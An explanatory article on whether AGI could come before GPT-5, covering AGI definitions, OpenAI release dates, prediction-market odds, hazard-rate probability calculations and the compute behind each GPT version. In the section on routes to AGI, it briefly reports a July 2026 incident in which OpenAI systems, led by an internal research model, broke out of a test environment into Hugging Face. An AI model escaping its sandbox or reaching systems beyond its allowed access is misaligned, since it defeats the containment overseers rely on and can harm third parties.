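# Could AGI arrive before GPT-5? Model names, release dates and AGI forecasts

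## What does it mean to ask whether AGI could come before GPT-5?

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next; ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. OpenAI released the previous major version, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. For more than two years afterwards, people used GPT-5, then unreleased, as a reference point for progress in AI. Some of them asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, might arrive first.

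Asking whether AGI could come before GPT-5 means comparing the dates of two different kinds of event. AGI arrives when some system has a certain capability, whereas GPT-5 arrived when OpenAI gave a product that name. Most of the confusion in the old debate comes from treating these as the same kind of event.

### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and it loses that status as better models appear. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* that OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead of a growing field of rivals by the time GPT-5 appeared.

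A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with pretraining, in which the laboratory feeds the model very large amounts of text and other data. The model predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. After enough repetitions, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar, law and chemistry, because all of these help the model predict the next fragment.

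Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, scoring can be as simple as checking that the answer is right or that the code passes its tests, so a laboratory can run it on an enormous scale. A reasoning model is one that has learned, through a lot of this kind of RL, to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, both released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, were reasoning models.

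Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers often estimate pretraining compute as six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. By that estimate, pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute matters here because of scaling, the idea that models get better as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Goldman describes scaling as the principle behind the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but notes that each leap costs exponentially more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the GPT-5 launch that further progress would take "an eyewatering amount of compute". GPT-6 Astra, the next model with a new whole number, came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs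 (the processors that do the arithmetic) in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the result to years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

This process doesn't produce "a GPT-5" at a definite moment. A laboratory can keep training a model that already works, and it can make several products from one pretrained model. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 contained more than one model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them.

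### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding definition. A chatbot that answers brilliantly but needs someone to steer it through every job is not highly autonomous. The systems must also outperform people, not just match them. Taken literally, "most economically valuable work" includes a great deal of nursing, building and driving, though many people who use the definition limit it to computer work without saying so.

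The definition is also vague. The charter includes no test or percentage, and it doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or specialists. Two people who accept the definition could therefore disagree by years about when a system met it.

Other definitions give other dates. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists some definitions going back to 1997. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that one in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required returns of around $100 billion. Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already existed for some years. So "could AGI come before GPT-5?" can't be answered until the person asking says which definition they mean. When people in this debate talked past each other, it was very often because they were using different definitions.

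### Why GPT-5 became a marker of time

The question refers to GPT-5 mostly because of OpenAI's numbering. OpenAI had released GPT-1 through GPT-4, each a clear improvement on the one before, so GPT-5 was the obvious next model to wait for. The table lists the numbered flagships, meaning the first model OpenAI released under each new whole number. Any model released in between, whatever its name, is an intermediate model.

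| Numbered flagship | Date | Time since the previous one | What happened on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | – | OpenAI published a paper and the model |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 8 months | Announcement; only a small version was public |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 15 months | Paper; outside developers got access later |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | about 34 months | Release to paying ChatGPT subscribers |
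| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 days (about 29 months) | Release to ChatGPT users, including free ones |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 days (about 13 months) | Release to a limited set of organisations |

Altman encouraged people to see each new number as a step up in ability. He told reporters that GPT-3 felt to him like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and that GPT-5 was the first that felt like a "PhD-level expert". These are impressions from someone selling the product, not measurements, but they fairly reflect what people thought the next number would mean.

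Forecasters started using the name "GPT-5" immediately. On 15 March 2023, one day after GPT-4 came out, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus posted *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), and about 1,200 people eventually predicted a date. Startup founders had a more practical interest, since a business that depends on what the next model can do has reason to plan around its release date. The software developer Allen Pike recounts how Altman warned companies that built minor improvements on top of GPT-4, "We're gonna steamroll you." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested asking a company whether a model 100 times better would excite it, since the healthy ones were already asking when the next model was coming. GPT-5 then took longer to arrive than many in the industry had expected, which gave the name more time to become established.

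As a clock, though, the series is poor. The gaps run from 8 months to 34, and their mean of about 20 months describes none of them well. Someone who took the 877 days before GPT-5 and simply repeated them would have expected GPT-6 around New Year 2028. The crowd did better than that, but still missed: in November 2025 a Metaculus question listed beside H559's had a median of 27 May 2027 for GPT-6, with a quarter of the probability before 27 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra beat even the earlier of those dates by almost two months. (Only 17 people had forecast, so one shouldn't read much into the miss.)

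### Trained, announced, released

A model can be said to have "come out" at several different points, and the history of GPT-6 Astra shows most of them. OpenAI had a working Astra for some time before anyone outside could use it. Axios reported that the company slowed the release for extra safety tests after judging that the model's hacking ability might reach the level it classes as critical. In the week of the launch, OpenAI said the model was coming soon. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September 2026. Business and Pro customers followed a day later, and $20-a-month subscribers a few hours after that, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*.

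Free users had to wait until 8 October for GPT-6, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 with visuals, interactive features and faster responses*. They got a model called GPT-6 Luna, while paying users got GPT-6 Sol. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports that only the Pro setting runs Astra in ordinary chat, so free users got a model named GPT-6 but not the flagship.

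People who bet on release dates have to write rules for what counts as a release. Under the rules of *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, GPT-5 counted as released once any consumer willing to pay could use it in at least four of nine listed countries. A smaller version released ahead of the largest one did not count. By these rules, GPT-6 Astra came out on 4 September 2026 at the earliest, only a day later than the date in the table. They move GPT-2's date by nine months, because OpenAI held back the full model until November 2019.

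The choice of stage matters more for AGI, because a capability exists as soon as a trained model has it, whether or not the public can use that model. If GPT-5 had been AGI, OpenAI would have had AGI for a while before releasing the model on 7 August 2025. AGI would then have come "before GPT-5" even though the two were the same model. I suspect nobody who asked the question meant that.

The question has to compare the same kind of date (training with training, or release with release) and ask about a system other than GPT-5. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes for any model that turns out to be AGI, because a model is trained before it is released.

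### A capability and a name

OpenAI could have changed GPT-5's release date without changing the technology. It launched the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* lists gpt-5-thinking as o3's replacement. If OpenAI had sold o3 as GPT-5, GPT-5 would have arrived about four months earlier. OpenAI could also have dropped the number, and a Manifold question about GPT-5 and near-term AGI included a warning to bettors that the next flagship might have a different name. Even after launch, a model can appear under more than one name. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* explains that Astra appears in the ordinary ChatGPT menu as "GPT-6 Pro".

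A company doesn't have that sort of control over when a capability comes to exist, but it can decide when to *say* that it has built AGI. That declaration is a separate event with its own date. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* was a bet on the declaration alone. At one point before the launch it stood at 9%, with only a dozen traders, and it resolved to "no" the day after GPT-5 came out. The declaration could also have financial consequences. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly let OpenAI restrict Microsoft's access to its newest models if OpenAI's board determined that it had achieved AGI.

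Metaculus could record the release of GPT-5 to the hour, but the date reflects a commercial decision. The arrival of AGI would matter far more, but nobody will be able to date it that precisely, or perhaps even to the year.

### Is the question still open?

Under a demanding definition of AGI such as the charter's, GPT-5 came first. OpenAI told VentureBeat that the model did not reach "the threshold of fully human-level AGI" and named persistent memory, autonomy and adaptability among its limitations. Altman added that it could not keep learning once in use, which he thought an AGI should do. A company launching a product has reason to promote it, so the denial deserves some weight, although the Microsoft contract makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge.

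Test results also suggest that GPT-5 is not AGI. In OpenAI's own comparison, across tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 with reasoning was as good as or better than experts in roughly half the cases. That is impressive but still some way short of outperforming humans at most valuable work with little supervision. ScienceAlert's *Release of ChatGPT-5 'Beginning of a New Era For Humanity'* reported Elon Musk's claim that his company's Grok 4 Heavy "was smarter" than GPT-5. Even if true, this would not mean that another laboratory had reached AGI first, because a model can be smarter than GPT-5 and still fall well short of the charter's standard.

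Some people set a lower bar for AGI. The researcher Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it handles almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a well-educated teenager. If he is right, AGI arrived more than two years before GPT-5. Others put it later. Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought AGI had arrived, though NDTV noted that OpenAI's official documents on the model did not formally declare this.

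Anyone who thinks AGI is still to come can ask the same question about the next numbered flagship, presumably GPT-7. The newest model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, is an intermediate release; Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) dates it to 17 November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The old ambiguities carry over. For example, if OpenAI stops using whole numbers and never releases a GPT-7, AGI will count as coming before GPT-7 whenever it arrives, if it ever does.

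## How can one estimate the chance that AGI comes before a named model?

Once a forecaster has chosen a definition of AGI and the kind of date to compare, a simple calculation gives the chance that one uncertain date falls before the other. Most of the difficulty comes from the inputs and, less obviously, from the model's name.

### The calculation

The first input is f_A(t), a probability density for the date of AGI. The chance that AGI arrives in a short interval dt around time t is f_A(t) dt. The second input is S_G(t), the chance that the laboratory still hasn't released the named model at time t. It starts at 1 today and falls as the likely release dates pass.

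For AGI to win the race at time t, it has to arrive at that moment and the model must still be unreleased. If the two dates are independent, meaning that news about one would not change anyone's estimate of the other, these two probabilities multiply. Adding up the products over all future times gives

P(AGI first) = ∫ f_A(t) S_G(t) dt

The integral becomes very simple when both events have a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the hazard of AGI a and the hazard of the release g. Then f_A(t) = a·e^(−at) and S_G(t) = e^(−gt), and the integral comes to

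P(AGI first) = a / (a + g)

If AGI and the model's release have constant hazard rates a and g, the probability that AGI comes first is a/(a + g), its share of the combined rate. With an AGI hazard of 5% a year and a release hazard of 40% a year, that probability is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%.

If AGI is improbable over the period in question, the chance that it arrives before the model is close to a times the expected wait for the release in years, where a is roughly the chance of AGI in each year. The exact shape of the release distribution hardly matters. A constant hazard describes a product launch badly, since it implies that a model two years in the making is no closer to release than on the day work began, but assuming one does little harm to this estimate.

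### GPT-5, as seen in April 2025

The users of Manifold bet on a whole series of GPT-5 questions, one for each month, and the prices together form a ladder of release odds. In a copy from April 2025, about four months before the launch, the ladder stood like this:

| GPT-5 released before | Traders' probability | Chance it is still unreleased (S_G) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1% | 99% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 90% |
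| July 2025 | 31% | 69% |
| August 2025 | 46% | 54% |
| September 2025 | 70% | 30% |
| October 2025 | 84% | 16% |
| November 2025 | 90% | 10% |

The expected wait is the area under S_G. Starting in mid-April, the rest of that month contributes about 0.5 months, because a release was almost out of the question. May contributes the average of 99% and 90%, or 0.95 months, and June 0.80. July adds 0.62, August 0.42, September 0.23 and October 0.13, which makes a little over 3.6 months. The last 10% of probability adds perhaps another half month, since traders still gave a 5% chance that GPT-5 would not be out by February 2026. The total is about 4.1 months. (The ladder crosses 50% around 6 August, one day before the actual release. Some of that was luck, as the question for January had only 33 traders.)

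If the AGI hazard is 5% a year, multiplying it by 4.1/12 of a year gives a 1.7% chance that AGI would arrive before GPT-5. The next table repeats the calculation for other hazards and for an expected wait of two and a half years, which is close to the actual time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Assumed AGI hazard | Wait of about 4 months | Wait of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.3% | 2.4% |
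| 5% a year | 1.7% | 11% |
| 20% a year | 6.5% | 33% |

The right-hand column uses a/(a + g) with g = 0.4. If the release were certain to come after exactly two and a half years, the bottom figure would be 39% and the other two would barely change. So the length of the wait matters for everyone, but the shape of its distribution matters only for people who think AGI is close. Someone who held the hazard at 5% and correctly guessed the remaining wait each time would have lowered their estimate from 11% just after GPT-4 to under 2% in April 2025, without learning anything about AGI.

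One can check the assumed 5% against other prices. In the same week, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and related questions stood at 5% for AGI before 2026 and 19% before 2027. These prices imply a hazard of about 7% a year for the rest of 2025 and 16% for 2026. Combining those rates with the GPT-5 ladder gives a chance of about 2.6% that AGI comes before GPT-5.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. About a month earlier, one trader had pushed the 2026 price from 10% to 5% with a single bet of 4,000 units of play money. With the price at 10%, the estimate would have been nearer 5%. The prices for later years were also inconsistent, with AGI at 79% before 2038 but 78% before 2039. The creator of the questions had deleted their account, and the remaining users were arguing about what should count as AGI. Some wanted a long Turing test, in which judges who know AI well try to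 tell a machine from people by conversation. Others preferred a "drop-in remote worker" able to do anything a person can do online. Others wanted to keep the original wording, which also required the system to "learn quickly, and learn from experience".

Prices from a year later make 20% look less extreme. An April 2026 copy of Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These odds imply a hazard above 20% a year for the rest of 2026 and about 14% a year after that. However, they cover only an announcement by one company, which could announce AGI without having it.

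### Bets on "AGI before X"

The Manifold page lists eight questions on whether AGI will arrive before events other than language model releases. In April 2025, traders gave AGI a 33% chance of arriving before a human walks on the Moon again, 50% before Vladimir Putin stops leading Russia, 56% before fusion reactors and 69% before a human walks on Mars.

AGI is the same in all of these, so the differences come entirely from the other event. If the date of that event were certain, the formula would simply give the AGI ladder's probability for that date. The ladder reached 34% for AGI before 2028 and 69% before 2032, so traders were pricing the Moon landing roughly as if it would happen at the end of 2027, and the Mars landing at the end of 2031. A human on Mars by 2031 seems very early. Probably few people had compared the two sets of prices.

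Only causes that act before either event can change which comes first. Even if AGI would soon deliver fusion, that is no reason to think AGI is likely to come before fusion, because AGI could affect the date of fusion only after AGI had arrived.

Prices of this kind can also mislead when the rules set a payout for the case where neither event happens. In May 2026, traders on Polymarket's *Apa yang akan terjadi sebelum GTA VI?* (Indonesian for "What will happen before GTA VI?") priced the return of Jesus Christ before the video game Grand Theft Auto VI at 49%. The market paid out half if neither event had happened by 31 July 2026. Traders expected the game to miss that date, so even a bet on something impossible was worth about 50 cents on the dollar.

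GPT-6 stood at 66% on the same list. If p was the chance that GPT-6 would come out by the end of July, and the game was certain not to come out by then, a bet on GPT-6 was worth p + (1 − p)/2. Setting that equal to 0.66 gives p = 32%, about half the listed figure. GPT-6 did miss the deadline.

### When the two dates share causes

The dates of AGI and of the next flagship model are not fully independent. A research breakthrough would bring both forward, and a general slowdown, such as one caused by a shortage of chips or money, would delay both. A safety hold would delay only the flagship's release, because the laboratory would already have the model.

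The table shows the effect of each, using invented numbers. In the ordinary scenario, the AGI hazard is 5% a year and the expected wait for the model is 2.5 years, so AGI has an 11.1% chance of coming first. Each row adds a second, equally probable scenario.

| Second scenario | AGI hazard in it | Expected wait in it | AGI first, in that scenario | AGI first, averaged over both scenarios | Answer if one wrongly assumes independence |
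|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 20% a year | 1 year | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.5% |
| General slowdown | 2% a year | 5 years | 9.1% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Safety hold | 5% a year | 3.5 years | 14.9% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

In the breakthrough and slowdown scenarios, assuming independence leads us to overestimate the chance that AGI comes first. The formula pairs every AGI date with every release date, so it includes cases where AGI research advances quickly but OpenAI takes years to release its next product. Those cases heavily favour AGI, but they don't occur in either scenario.

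The breakthrough raises the probability only because it increases the hazard of AGI by a larger factor than the hazard of the release. If it had doubled both hazards, the probability would have stayed at 11.1%, since a/(a + g) doesn't change when a and g grow in proportion. It is hard to say which event a real breakthrough would help more. A laboratory might turn a new idea into a product within months while AGI still needed several other ideas. But a release also requires safety tests and server capacity, which no research insight can speed up.

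Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic's Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes* reports that in 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, and Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after an export control order of 12 June. These decisions changed only the models' availability, whereas a pause in training also delays the capability. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. For forecasting purposes, that was a small slowdown at one company.

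Traders still thought GPT-6 Astra would probably be released by 30 September after OpenAI said on 7 August that it was slowing the release. Sun Media's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) reported that the odds were about 78% in July, and they were still about 72% in mid-August.

The safety-hold row doesn't account for what a hold may indicate about AI progress. Laboratories hold a model back when they think it may be dangerously capable, so news of a hold is some evidence that AI is more advanced than people believed. If the forecaster responded by raising the AGI hazard from 5% to 20% a year, the chance of AGI first in the hold scenario would rise from 15% to 41%. Whether such a large increase is justified depends on the reason for the hold. Astra's hacking ability, for example, is relevant to only part of what the charter's definition requires.

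### When the laboratory chooses the name

The calculation so far assumes that the named model is not itself AGI. In March 2023 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023) wrote that he had heard GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. He later added that some people at OpenAI believed this, but that it was not a consensus there. If they had been right, AGI and GPT-5 would have arrived together.

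A third alarm clock takes care of this. Suppose again that AGI arrives from elsewhere at 5% a year and that the release comes at 40% a year, but that one release in ten would be AGI itself. The release clock then splits into an ordinary release at 36% a year and a release that is also AGI at 4%. All three clocks together ring at 45% a year, so:

- AGI from elsewhere comes first with probability 0.05/0.45, or 11%.
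- An ordinary model comes first with probability 0.36/0.45, or 80%.
- The two events coincide with probability 0.04/0.45, or 9%.

For the same forecasts, the estimate is 20% if "before" includes ties and 11% if it doesn't.

The chance that the laboratory retires the name has an even larger effect. If the name is never used, AGI comes first as long as it arrives at some point. So if r is the chance that the name is never used and q is the chance that AGI ever arrives, the total is (1 − r) times the original estimate plus r times q. With the 1.7% estimate from April 2025, a 5% chance of retirement and a q close to 1, the total is 6.6%. That is almost four times the original estimate, and about three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the name is retired.

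It is hard to tell how seriously traders take this risk. In about the second week of August 2026, Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, which copies prices from Polymarket, listed a 43% chance that GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. On 19 August, Sun Media reported odds of about 72% for the same deadline on a separate question about "Astra", the codename. Some of the gap might reflect doubt about whether OpenAI would call Astra GPT-6. But the prices are some days apart, the GPT-6 price had fallen 13.5 points within a day to reach 43%, and the sums at stake were small. The rules of the GPT-6 question should also have limited the naming risk, because they accepted a model with a different name if people recognised it as GPT-5's successor.

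### Rules for ties, new names and staged releases

Anyone writing such a question should first decide how to handle a tie, where the named model is itself the first AGI. The cleanest solution is to offer "same system" as a third answer, or the rules can require AGI to be a different system from the named model. Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI* covers a related case, in which several AGI systems become available at the same time. The system whose Turing test results come out first decides the bet. If all the results come out together, every answer that fits at least one of the systems wins, so "less than 1 trillion parameters" and "more than 1 trillion parameters" could both be correct.

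Question writers have tried two ways to handle renaming. The GPT-6 rules in Orrery accept either the literal name or a recognised successor, "similar to the progression from GPT-3 to GPT-4", and exclude anything like GPT-5.5. This protects against a change of brand, but someone has to judge what people "recognise", and under the rules that depends on OpenAI's own information and a consensus of credible reporting. The other way is to follow the codename, as Polymarket (2026) did with Astra, which works for one particular system if the laboratory doesn't abandon it or split it into several products. The Astra rules also sensibly exclude placeholder text and mistaken labels on OpenAI's website. Either way, the question needs a closing date, and "no winner" should be a separate answer so that the price doesn't drift towards 50%, as it did with Grand Theft Auto.

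When a model is released in stages, forecasters have to decide who must have access for it to count as released. OpenAI began the rollout of GPT-6 Astra with private access, which didn't satisfy the GPT-6 rules, although an open waiting list would have. Manifold's rule for GPT-5 was more exact. If OpenAI was still limiting access at the deadline, most paying accounts at least a week old had to be able to use the model in at least four of the listed countries.

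The AGI side of the question needs the same care, which it often doesn't get. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that scores a system on ten cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 58%. In this market, AGI arrives when customers outside the developer can use a system that scores above 95%, provided someone announces the score within six months. But some of the competing events can happen inside a laboratory, such as a finding by METR or a similar organisation that a system, "not necessarily released", could sustain itself indefinitely. An unreleased system can therefore trigger these events but can't count as AGI, which makes it more likely that they come "before AGI".

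### Three routes by which AGI could come first

AGI can beat a named model by one of three routes, and their hazards add up to a.

**Another laboratory** could reach AGI first. In late 2025 The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold prediction markets. In March 2026 Manifold traders gave DeepMind and OpenAI the same 12% chance of announcing AGI before 2027. If those odds reflect the laboratories' real prospects, other laboratories accounted for at least half of the AGI hazard, and a forecaster who followed only OpenAI's progress would have set *a* much too low. A hold on OpenAI's next flagship also leaves rivals free to continue, unless the government stops them too.

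**The same laboratory could use a different name.** OpenAI might reach AGI with an intermediate model released before GPT-6, just as it released o3 before GPT-5. How much this possibility raises the chance depends on the rules for what counts as GPT-6. If "GPT-5.5 or similar" can never count, an AGI that OpenAI called GPT-5.9 would arrive before GPT-6. If OpenAI gave the same system a new name, reporters might well recognise it as the successor to GPT-5, which would make the result a tie.

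**An unreleased internal system** is the hardest case to settle. Laboratories run some models that they never intend to sell. Standart reports that an internal research model played a leading part in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI systems broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Outsiders might learn of an internal AGI months late or never, so a forecasting question that counts internal systems has to allow a decision after the fact. Requiring public deployment excludes these systems. If they account for 1 percentage point of the 5% annual hazard, excluding them lowers the answer for a wait of 2.5 years from 11% to 9%.

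## What does a model's version number tell us about its size and ability?

Many of the people who asked in 2023 whether AGI could come before GPT-5 expected GPT-5 to use roughly 100 times as much training compute as GPT-4, because they believed each earlier whole-number version had brought an increase of about that size. This was roughly true up to GPT-4, but GPT-5 did not follow the pattern.

### The 100-times rule

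OpenAI published the parameter counts of GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 but did not disclose GPT-4's, so the last row of this table uses outside estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | about 8 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | about 10²¹ | about 12 times |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | about 3 × 10²³ | about 300 times |
| GPT-4 | perhaps over 1 trillion, with about 200 billion active | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 70 times |

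The GPT-1 figure comes from OpenAI's statement that training took just under one petaflop/s-day, or a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. For GPT-2, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repeats of the training run, which puts one run at 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, also puts GPT-3 at roughly 10²³ FLOP in its *Large-Scale AI Models* database.

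Epoch AI used the hardware and the length of the training run to estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Leaked data, which Transformer cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that for 95 days, the total matches Epoch AI's estimate.

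Over the three steps, compute grew by an average of a little over 60 times per whole version number. That is close enough to 100 for a rule of thumb, but the individual steps range from 12 to 300 times, and estimates for the oldest models can be several times too high or too low.

Parameter counts fit the rule much less well, so even while it held, a whole version number was a poor guide to how many parameters a model had. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* describes GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If about 200 billion were active, then by the six-operations estimate OpenAI trained it on some 17 trillion tokens. That would be nearly 60 times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on, with hardly more active parameters.

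People outside OpenAI were using the rule before the company confirmed it. In 2024 a forum user called dogesator wrote that a whole version number meant 100 times the raw compute and half a number meant 10 times. New clusters of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips allowed about 15 times GPT-4's compute, so dogesator expected the models trained on them to be "GPT-4.5 level". In February 2025 Altman told an audience at the University of Tokyo that each GPT number had been very close to 100 times the last, and that OpenAI had internally reached about 4.5. Engineering notes titled *GPT-4.5* quote an OpenAI video from around the same time, in which a team member describes the convention as "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment".

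Written as a formula, with C for a model's training compute, the rule is

version number = 4 + ½ log₁₀(C / C of GPT-4)

Ten times GPT-4's compute gives version 4.5, and 100 times gives version 5. The formula works for any company's model, so one can use Epoch AI's estimates to work out what OpenAI's old convention would have called some well-known models of 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Number under the rule |
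|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 |

None of them reaches 5. The entry for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who tried the model before its release, put its pretraining compute at 10 times GPT-4's, according to *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. Interconnects reached the same figure by multiplying two guesses, five times the parameters and twice the data. Epoch AI's figure seems to come from benchmark scores. If so, a model that performs badly for its size will look smaller than it is.

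### How GPT-5 broke the rule

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the last model to follow the convention. Fortune (2025) reported that it was also the last that OpenAI would build by scaling up pretraining alone. It also reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for the model as for GPT-4o. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic.

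GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5, and OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model, so this is a judgement. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest argument for it.

Until 2024, most AI labs used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning (RL). Around September 2024, researchers found RL techniques for reasoning that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it adds about 2% to the compute needed, while tripling pretraining adds about 200%.

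Epoch AI then estimates that the reasoning techniques let a lab cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the reasoning techniques, the same post-training would need only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

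OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it could have made a still better model by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. RL requires many experiments and specially made training tasks. The experiments are slower on a large model because it has to attempt each task many times and each attempt takes more compute. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So it took a smaller model, did as much RL on it as it could, and released the result in August 2025.

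The argument is plausible, but its middle steps are inferences about what happened inside OpenAI. The conclusion also applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including all the experiments, probably took *more* compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A small model may still take a lot of compute to train. If OpenAI spent as long on RL as on pretraining, the final run could have used several times as much compute as the model's size suggests. Epoch AI also points out that if a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

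Epoch AI expected the exception to be short. It cites an estimate that RL compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would go from 1% of pretraining compute to equal with it in eight months, after which tripling RL would roughly double total training compute. Laboratories could then no longer improve models this way with little extra compute, and GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. The first part of this has happened. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, states that RL now makes up most of the compute in training.

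### Where GPT-6 Astra falls on the old scale

The forecast about GPT-6 also seems to have been right. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios reported that it was OpenAI's largest ever, so it must have been larger than GPT-4.5's. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the run used the company's Grace Blackwell systems.

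The number of GPUs limits how much compute a training run could have used. One GPU in these systems can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, a typical figure, the cluster did 10²⁰ useful operations per second. Over three months, that comes to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 37 times as much as GPT-4 used. Under the rule, such a model would be GPT-4.8. If OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the total would double and the model would be GPT-4.9.

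A GPT-6 that followed the rule would need 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The same cluster would have taken over 60 years to train it. No plausible error in the assumptions is large enough to account for that difference, so GPT-6's version number can't follow the rule that GPT-4's did.

The growth of the industry's largest training runs provides a check on this. Epoch AI puts that growth at about five times a year, and 80,000 Hours puts it at more than four. At those rates, training runs would have grown about 120 to 270 times between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra, so a model exactly on trend would be a GPT-5.0 to GPT-5.2. By either method, Astra is about as big as people in 2023 expected *GPT-5* to be. Its pretraining alone may not be that big. If more than half of the run went to RL, the pretraining part could be no larger than Grok-3's total.

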